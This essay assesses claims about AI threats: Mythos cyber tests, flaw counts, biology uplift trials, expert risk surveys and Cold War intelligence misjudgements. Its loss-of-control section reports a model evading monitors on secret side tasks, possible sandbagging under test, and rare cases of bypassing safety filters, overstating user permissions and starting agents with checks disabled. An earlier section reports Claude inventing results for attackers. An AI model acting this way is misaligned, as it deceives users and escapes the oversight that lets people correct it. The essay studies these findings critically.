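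Even if the small models had done everything claimed for them, the sceptics' conclusion would not have followed. It would have been pointless for Anthropic to restrict Mythos, but the danger would have been greater, because anyone could already have downloaded a model that could find such flaws.

### Tests on networks that nobody was defending

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also used a "cyber range", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps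 on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Nobody was defending the simulated network, and Mythos faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a model completes all 32 steps in 60 per cent of attempts when nobody is watching, and that on a defended network each step has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who ends the attack. The chance of success falls to:

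0.6 × 0.95<sup>32</sup> ≈ 0.12

If each step has a 1 per cent chance of raising the alarm, the model succeeds about 43 per cent of the time. The danger to a real company therefore depends heavily on the chance of detection at each step, which the test did not measure.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported stronger results from a newer version of Mythos Preview. The model finished the first range in six of ten attempts and a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. The rise from three to six on the first range is weak evidence of improvement by itself. A model with a constant 45 per cent chance of success would finish three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. The second range's results are better evidence, because the earlier version had failed to complete it.

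Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity test and Mythos scored 83.1 per cent, a gain Newport called "solid incremental progress". But scores near the top of a test cannot rise much, however good the model is, and the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4 per cent to 16.9 per cent. AISI's testing met the same limit. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks in one test suite on every attempt, so the suite could not measure whether it could do harder ones.

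Harder tests produced clearer results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The two models differed most in building attacks from known flaws. According to the LessWrong essay, one test used 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos achieved the most serious kind of attack on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

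Epoch AI also explained why people disagreed in good faith about how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners were using a stronger one. People who said the two models were equal were often right about the version in the tests they had read.

It is less clear whether Mythos was also much better at *finding* flaws. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April and credited Mythos with 271 of them. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organisations in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues had themselves written that Opus 4.6 found serious flaws almost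 everywhere they looked.

Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI systems. Only one of the five problems Mythos reported was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the publicity around the model a "marketing stunt". Fort later said that AISLE had found six more flaws in curl after the Mythos scan. His *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports three more in FreeBSD. Fort has a product to sell, but the flaws are on public record. So Anthropic's claim of a leap holds for building attacks but remains doubtful for finding flaws. Newport was wrong to suggest that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few tests.

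### How many flaws, and who had checked them

In April, the announcement's most quoted claim, "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", depended mostly on the model's own severity ratings. Contractors hired by Carlini and colleagues had reviewed 198 reports and given exactly the same rating as the model in 89 per cent of them.

The model's severity ratings looked less reliable as people checked more of them. Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026), from 22 May, covers 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent firms, found that 90.6 per cent were real but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. The software's maintainers were stricter still. In published findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 per cent,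 according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

Anthropic also counted different things at different times. The last three rows below come from a public dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws found by any of its models.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May | over 10,000 | Flaws rated high or critical, found by Anthropic and its partners |
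| 22 May | 6,202 | Open-source flaws that the model itself rated high or critical |
| 22 May | 1,094 | Those that reviewers had confirmed as high or critical |
| 2 November | 37,966 | Possible flaws of any severity |
| 2 November | 6,009 | Flaws that outside firms had confirmed as real |
| 2 November | 629 | Flaws known to have been fixed |

A journalist could describe almost any number in this table as "vulnerabilities found by AI". Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some asked Anthropic to slow down, so the small number of fixes does not show that the remaining flaws are imaginary. The figure for flaws "confirmed as real" includes some that maintainers may never fix because attackers can hardly reach them, so a confirmed flaw does not necessarily matter.

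Anthropic was right to say "thousands" but too confident in the model's severity ratings. If 62.4 per cent of the 6,202 open-source flaws are as serious as the model rated them, there are nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Applying the maintainers' stricter ratings would probably still leave about 3,000.

In June, Schneier complained about having to take so much of this on trust. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixed flaws at the time, while the ledger behind it listed 202. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use, but it could have made the totals consistent without helping attackers.

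Schneier overstated his case when he wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A few days later, Epoch AI looked at all the public evidence and could not tell whether Mythos was better.

### The release in June

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing models like Mythos. Less than three weeks later it put such a model on general sale with added safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus called this a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release". He traced it to 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that generates text, because it feared misuse. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full one that November. Some of the people responsible later founded Anthropic.

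A company seeking publicity would warn first and release later, but so would one that wanted to give defenders time, so the sequence alone cannot show whether a warning was sincere. In Anthropic's case defenders did use the time, as Mozilla's repairs show. The speed of the change is harder to explain. Either the safeguards improved a great deal in 18 days, or Anthropic was already close to finishing them when it wrote that nobody had strong enough safeguards. It could have avoided the doubt by saying in May what test the safeguards had to pass.

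### The attacks that came in the autumn

For several months there was little sign of the harm that Anthropic and the newspapers had warned about. In July, UC Today's *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown?* reported a VulnCheck study of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3 per cent). They had used one of the 126 published flaws from Anthropic's project.

This was reassuring about those flaws, but it gave little evidence of what would happen when attackers had good models of their own. The study covered flaws that defenders had found and usually had a chance to fix. An attacker who uses AI to find a flaw does not report it, so the flaw may never appear in such a study.

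On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts still had not seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as they were being discovered.

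Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The rise had therefore begun before the two articles that reported no clear sign of it. Those articles covered attacks in general, and AI-assisted attacks could have grown considerably without changing the total much. Victims also take time to discover and report an attack. Sceptics who treated the quiet summer as proof that the warnings were unfounded had not allowed for this.

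The attacks also differed from the alarmed newspaper accounts of April. According to the NCSC, attackers were combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would have lacked. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Anthropic had warned in April that AI could make attacks "much more frequent and destructive". The predicted rise in frequency has begun, largely through weaker models than the one Anthropic was worried about.

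AISI's tests have since become harder. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had just solved the institute's most difficult range, which had no planted flaws. NCSC's own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), treats the result as a change in the risk facing every organisation. The April results, favourable or not, are evidence about a much older model.

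### A percentage, a thought experiment and a spying campaign

Three earlier claims about AI spread widely before anyone checked them properly. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school and the company Safe Security wrote in a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, that 80 per cent of the more than 2,800 ransomware attacks they had examined were AI-driven. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

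The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper gave no evidence for listing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. The list even included Emotet, malicious software that had been prominent years earlier. MIT took the paper down in late 2025, and its authors said they were revising it.

The 80 per cent figure had no clear meaning. If "AI-driven" covers any attack in which a criminal used a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email, 80 per cent might be too low. If it means that an AI system chose the victim and ran the attack, the true figure for those years was probably close to zero. Readers naturally pictured something like the second. The rise in AI-assisted attacks in 2026 does not prove the paper right, because the paper described earlier attacks and had not shown that AI drove them.

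At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying missile sites. He said that when its human operator told it not to attack, the drone killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from its goal. The society's conference summary described this as a simulated test, and news outlets around the world repeated the story.

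The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, and he added that nobody needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

He may be right that the scenario is plausible. Researchers have long known that a system rewarded for one thing may pursue it in ways its designers did not want. But a thought experiment shows only what its author can imagine, whereas a test can surprise the tester. Readers who believed the Air Force had seen this happen had good reason to raise their estimate of the danger. The correction removed that reason, but it reached far fewer readers.

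Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is a harder case because the company was describing an event it had seen in its own records. It reported in November that a group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It said Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions.

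Critics mostly accepted that someone had misused Claude but disputed the rest of Anthropic's account. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that security teams normally share to help others look for the same intruder, so outsiders could not check the link to China or how independently Claude had worked. The 80 to 90 per cent figure also had no clear unit. If a program sends a thousand routine requests while a person makes five decisions, the program has done nearly all the work as measured by actions, but perhaps very little as measured by important decisions.

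The day after publication, the company corrected its claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The AI had made thousands in total, often several per second. The company had also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results to the attackers and sometimes invented them, which a company that only wanted to advertise a powerful model would have left out. AISI's later tests make it more believable that a model could do most of the work in such a campaign, but they cannot confirm that Claude did so in this one.

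### Blaming AI for a computer failure

A false claim about AI could also start from a real failure whose cause nobody yet knows. Suppose 50 large organisations each have one serious computer outage a year on average, at random and independently. In about three weeks out of four, at most one of them will have an outage. But there is about a 58 per cent chance that, at least once in the year, four or more will have outages in the same week.

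Chance alone would produce such a week in most years, but someone who lived through one after months of news about AI and hacking might well suspect a coordinated attack. Investigators would need evidence from the failed systems, such as traces of an intruder, before they could blame AI.

AI could also contribute to an outage without any attack. If a company rushed to install fixes for flaws that AI had found, one of those fixes might break the system.

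## From what a model can do to the probability of a catastrophe

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 58 per cent on a virology test on which human experts average 22 per cent. To use the model in an attack, a terrorist would first have to get hold of Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, or get past the safeguards on the public version. They would also have to notice the model's mistakes, do laboratory work that no written test covers, and find a way to spread the disease. The two scores alone therefore don't show that a terrorist with the model would be more dangerous than a virologist.

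An assessor who infers deaths directly from a model's test score inflates the threat. Assessors can also underestimate the threat, for example if the people in a trial use the model badly, or if the assessor considers only one way of causing the harm. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests of the model, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from it, and uplift trials, which compare people with and without the model.

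### Exams and expert ratings

Automated tests are cheap, and developers can repeat them on every new model. For a long time the results were also reassuring, because models knew less than experts and so could hardly replace them. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, points out that this argument no longer works. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

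Automatic scoring adds its own errors. Anthropic warns that one of its tests of model-designed DNA may fail designs that would work and pass others that would not. It plans to drop the test.

Expert ratings cover more of the process. In April 2026 Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists try to plan a catastrophic attack with Claude Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few experts in the world could offer. In September, two of three chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 a 3, and the third gave it a 0.

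With so few raters, the result depends heavily on whom the company asks. Several of the April specialists said the model helped most where the user knew least, but one cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. A rater also cannot tell how well the same person would have done without the model, so researchers need a comparison group.

### Trials that compare people with and without AI

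In the largest laboratory trial, held in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, novices spent eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In another trial, novices worked on biology problems on a computer (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). In an Amazon trial, people with minimal technical training wrote attack plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used AI (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a laboratory protocol. In all four trials, the comparison group had the internet but no AI model.

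| Task | Participants | Result (95% intervals in brackets) |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | 77 novices with AI, 76 without | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI and 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Problems on a computer | 57 novices | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times as high with AI (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Attack plans | 527 people across four types of weapon | No material uplift for biological weapons |
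| Written protocol | 12 biologists with Mythos Preview, 6 without AI | Significantly better protocols with AI, but none complete |

The laboratory trial's finding of "no significant difference" does not mean that AI was no help. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four of them with AI. The interval is so wide that AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

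Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage, and 69 per cent of that group succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial had produced few successes, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the AI users came to see AI as somewhat less useful, while the people working without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

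The computer trial found a much clearer effect, but its size is easy to exaggerate. Zhang and colleagues wrote that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, repeated this. The figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The difference between the two measures grows when accuracy without AI is higher. If half the answers had been right without AI, the same odds ratio would have raised accuracy to 81 per cent, only 1.6 times as high.

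Gupta and colleagues show how much a conclusion can depend on the chosen measure. They counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, both for people who planned from scratch with AI and for people who used it to revise a plan. Only the uplift for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material, met this standard, and Amazon changed the model until it no longer did. Yet the model passed the test for expert-level instruction on all four types of weapon of mass destruction. Amazon could have truthfully announced either expert-level instruction on all four types or material help with only one.

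In Anthropic's trial, the protocols written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, and any one of these would have ruined the procedure. Participants using an older model, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 errors, and those using its successor, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a model may underperform when it detects that it is being tested, so Opus 4.6's worse result may not reflect its real ability. The Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three, and with only ten people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

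Trials can also understate what AI offers, because they measure the model and its user together. In the computer trial, AI models working alone often beat the novices using them. METR notes that 40 per cent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with failed experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise that paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI and asked them to protect a crop from an invented disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plant specialists' plans from the generalists'. The exercise had five teams and no group working without AI, so it is only weak evidence that skilled users get much more from a model than novices do.

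Estimates of how much a model helps attackers also depend on what it is compared with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compared the company's new model with an existing one, Kimi K3, in a small planning trial without laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. This is a sensible way to estimate what one more release would add, but it can miss a gradual rise. If ten releases in a row each gave attackers 10 per cent more help than the one before, every comparison would show only a small increase, but the help available would grow to 2.6 times its original level. In April Anthropic measured uplift against the tools of 2023, which avoids this problem but overstates the danger added by each new release.

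Two studies from 2024 found that access to an AI model had no significant effect. RAND gave some of its 15 teams only the internet and the others the internet plus an AI model. OpenAI tested GPT-4's effect on 50 biology experts and 50 students. The experts' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, which could have been chance. Both studies are now out of date because they tested models from 2023.

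Anthropic writes in the main text of its September document that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic training make and use a known weapon, and it "conservatively" treats the model as if it could. But in the summary at the front, Anthropic judges that the model "has" this capability. Treating the model as capable is a reasonable precaution, but a reader who sees only the summary will take it for a finding.

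### Multiplying the steps

Assessors can multiply the probabilities of the steps from a model to a disaster, as in the example of Iraq's tanker trucks. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. For a threat model with five steps:

0.5<sup>5</sup> ≈ 3 per cent

0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 17 per cent

0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 59 per cent

Two assessors who disagree moderately about every step can therefore differ almost twentyfold about the result. The laboratory trial shows the same effect on a small scale, since more than half of the novices could grow cells but only about one in 17 finished all three core tasks. A chain of steps protects against inflation because an alarmist has to defend each one, but a sceptic can easily lower the result unfairly by adding steps. Someone who splits each 0.7 step into two and gives both halves 0.7 again will get 3 per cent instead of 17 per cent without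 any new evidence.

A chain can also understate the risk if the assessor forgets that the steps are connected. Imagine that half of the groups attempting an attack are skilled and have a 0.9 chance at each of five steps, while the other half are unskilled and have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 3 per cent. But the share of groups that succeed is:

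0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 30 per cent

The answer is almost ten times as high because a group that gets through the first step is probably skilled. The assessor should have used 0.5 for the first step, 0.82 for the second and about 0.9 for each of the rest. AI could create the same pattern, since an attacker who gets good help with one step from a model will probably get good help with the next.

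Chains also leave out routes that nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that attackers and AI systems may both find such routes, and that the problem will grow as models become more capable. Ten independent routes with a 3.1 per cent chance each would give a 27 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, but if the same obstacle blocks all ten, the total stays close to 3 per cent. Links between the steps of one route therefore make a disaster more likely than the product of the steps' separate probabilities, while links between routes usually make it less likely than it would be if the routes were independent. Unknown routes are a good reason to give a wider range, but they don't justify any particular high number.

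A chain of this kind describes one attempt. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, an assessor also needs to know how many people will try, which no test of a model can measure.

### How experts put numbers on catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute used the laboratory trial to see how a result about novices would change people's estimates of the likelihood of a disaster. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with strong records of accurate prediction. The median respondent expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The virologists expected 40 per cent and the superforecasters 16 per cent.

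The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. After they learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts, the median fell to 0.2 per cent and the range narrowed. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, from 5 to 25 per cent, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent, roughly double the initial 0.3 per cent. The estimated risk presumably rose less than the success rate because respondents thought that most of the obstacles to an outbreak lay outside the laboratory.

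Other surveys have produced much higher numbers, largely because they asked about different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part. For each of 24 risks, those who knew the subject divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The table shows two of their answers alongside those from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament and its outbreak survey.

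| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists, 2025 | AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | mean 21% |
| The same panel | AI that pursues unintended goals causes harm on that scale by 2030 | mean about 17% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date given | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
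| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 0.38% |
| Superforecasters and biology experts | People cause an outbreak in 2028, with or without AI, that kills at least 100,000 or costs $1 trillion | median 0.3% |

A headline such as "experts see a one-in-five chance that AI weapons will kill a million people" would misreport the Delphi study, because a loss of $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, would also count as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

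The panel may also have been unusually worried. Some members had volunteered through a public form, and only 163 of the 826 invitees the researchers could track completed the survey. Members rated only the risks they worked on. The researchers acknowledge these limits and write that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks, from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, covers uncertainty about the panel's average, not about the true risk.

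The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took no new measures. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. But the risks overlap. For example, an AI-assisted pathogen could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring one.

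The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of experts. In the 2023 survey, other researchers estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, while the median for the broader question, whether AI would cause the same outcome in any way, was 5 per cent. A narrower event cannot be likelier than a broader one that includes it, so at least some of the difference must come from the wording or from who answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 per cent on a slightly altered version of the broader question, but people who attend an event about AI risk are not typical. The researchers' mean on the broader question was 16.2 per cent, about three times their median, because a minority gave very high answers.

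No AI catastrophe has happened so far, but that is very weak evidence about which of these estimates is right. A decade would pass without a catastrophe about 90 per cent of the time if the true risk were 1 per cent a year, and 99.9 per cent of the time if it were 0.01 per cent a year.

The numbers can still show what a group believes, which dangers it ranks highest and how far new evidence changes its mind. The institute also runs a panel that questions the same experts repeatedly, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as a way to separate real changes of opinion from noise. Accuracy on a related question is some evidence of good judgement, but it does not guarantee accuracy about a catastrophe. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the chance of an outbreak at 0.18 per cent, not far below everyone else's estimate,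 and the trial could not test that figure.

### Loss of control and artificial experiments

AI could also cause a catastrophe without a human attacker, if a system acted against its developers' wishes and nobody could stop it. Anthropic's threat model requires a system that people rely on heavily, that has wide access to sensitive assets, and that can both pursue a goal by itself and hide what it is doing. Uplift trials measure how much a system helps a person, so they cannot measure the danger from what the system itself would do.

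Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that tests can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. GPT-4 Turbo completed 5 per cent of the tasks in one test of hacking skill, and 71 per cent when other researchers gave it better tools. Tests for bad behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises it is being tested may behave well only during the test. A clean result is still some evidence, as it was in the search for Soviet missile sites, and it is stronger evidence if the test was likely to catch a dangerous model.

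Researchers often instruct a model to carry out a secret side task and see whether a monitor notices. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at completing such tasks undetected. These experiments support the claim that a model can hide what it is doing, but they do not show that it would do so without being told to.

A claim about deployed systems needs an experiment that closely resembles ordinary use. The model should have the same safeguards and tools as the deployed version, face situations like those it will meet in use, and receive no instruction to misbehave. Researchers should report how often the behaviour occurs across all runs, including those in which nothing happened. If they cannot meet all these conditions, they can remove the artificial features one at a time. If the behaviour continues without a suspicious instruction or an unrealistic opportunity, there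 is stronger reason to expect it in real use.

The same standard applies to the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues switched off the models' safety filters and supplied a fully equipped laboratory, so novices using ordinary public models at home would probably do worse. The trial provides much less evidence about trained biologists or the models of late 2026, either of which could do considerably better.

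Records of real use avoid some of these problems. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. In very rare cases, the model started other AI agents with their permission checks turned off. These events occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the monitored responses, or fewer than 100 per million. The true rate may be higher, because the monitoring could have missed some cases.

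Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. A catastrophe would require much more, including access to something that could cause enormous harm and enough time before anyone intervened. Even so, incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain, so it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

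## Real threats that were underestimated, and the price of each kind of error

In February 1960 American intelligence agencies still expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. They expected it to have 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could hit Western Europe but not the United States from Soviet soil, but it built 709. They had already underestimated Soviet medium bombers, expecting the number to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 there were more than twice as many.

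The agencies raised their missile forecast step by step, as Garthoff records:

| Date of estimate | Medium- and intermediate-range launchers expected |
|---|---|
| February and December 1960 | 250 by mid-1961, then no growth |
| June 1961 | 275–300 in 1965–66 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 in 1962–63 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 by 1965 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 in mid-1964 |
| Actual peak | 709 |

By the last of these estimates, the Soviet Union had completed about 600 launchers and was building 75 more, so analysts were mostly counting launchers that already existed.

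Garthoff blames mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about weapons that could cross an ocean and treated the rest as "peripheral". Soviet planners faced American and NATO nuclear forces close to their borders and wanted enough weapons to hit them. As late as October 1963, the agencies admitted "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking was lagging.

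The assumption that Moscow shared American priorities had also helped produce the missile gap. It led analysts to expect too many intercontinental weapons and too few shorter-range ones. A sceptic who halved every estimate would have improved the first forecast but worsened the second.

### The missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The first missiles had probably arrived there between 7 and 15 September.

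The estimators had considered the possibility. They wrote that such missiles would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but that sending them would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would risk a dangerous American reaction. Sherman Kent, whose board had drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He argued that no method can reliably predict when an opponent is about to make a serious mistake, and pointed out that the board had judged the American reaction correctly and that Khrushchev had misjudged it.

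Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, a review in the CIA's own journal, is more critical of the analysts. They assumed that Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Fidel Castro's revolution, and Smith found no sign that anyone had tested this assumption. Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba and calculated that missiles would prevent one if they were ready to fire before Washington discovered them, reasoning the analysts seem not to have considered.

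Some of the evidence available in September should have made the agencies less sure, although a reasonable estimate can still call an event unlikely that then happens. The fullest account is Lehman (1962), *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, a CIA memorandum written that November. It criticises the estimators for giving too little weight to the speed of the Soviet deliveries and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new equipment. Only a month before the estimate, Soviet crews had taken submarines on war patrols for Indonesia during its dispute with the Netherlands, a greater risk than Moscow usually ran for a friendly government.

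John McCone, the CIA's director, did suspect missiles. On 10 September he cabled from his holiday on the Riviera that he found it hard to explain such extensive and costly air defences in Cuba. He thought they might be meant to keep American aircraft away while the Soviet Union installed medium-range missiles. He was right, although the defences would also have made sense if Moscow only wanted to protect Castro. His argument was a good reason to raise the estimated probability of missiles and keep looking for them.

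The search slackened instead. On the day of McCone's cable, officials met at the White House to plan U-2 spy plane flights. One U-2 had just strayed over Soviet territory and another had been lost over China, so Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights across Cuba. The new routes avoided the known anti-aircraft missile sites, including those around San Cristóbal in the west, where the first nuclear missiles were going. Lehman found no record that anyone at the meeting raised the possibility of nuclear missiles in Cuba. A camera could have picked up the missiles' equipment from about 17 September, but no U-2 photographed it until 14 October.

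### A secret programme and a defector

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and at about the same time began a large new programme to develop them. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories working under civilian cover. They prepared plague, smallpox and other diseases for use as weapons.

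Western intelligence partly detected this programme. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, who served on Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff from 1987, says its officers were convinced by the mid-to-late 1980s that a substantial secret programme existed. But they knew only its outline, and they faced widespread scepticism. Sceptics often argued that the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 because they did not work, so the Soviet Union would not want any. Davis calls this "completely untrue", since the American weapons had worked well and President Nixon had given them up for political reasons.

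In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. Soviet leaders kept denying it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) presents internal papers in which the defence minister opposed even a limited exchange of information with the Americans, because it would contradict years of Soviet claims. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, but the foreign minister's prepared notes for a meeting with his American counterpart that August still included the line "We have no biological weapons."

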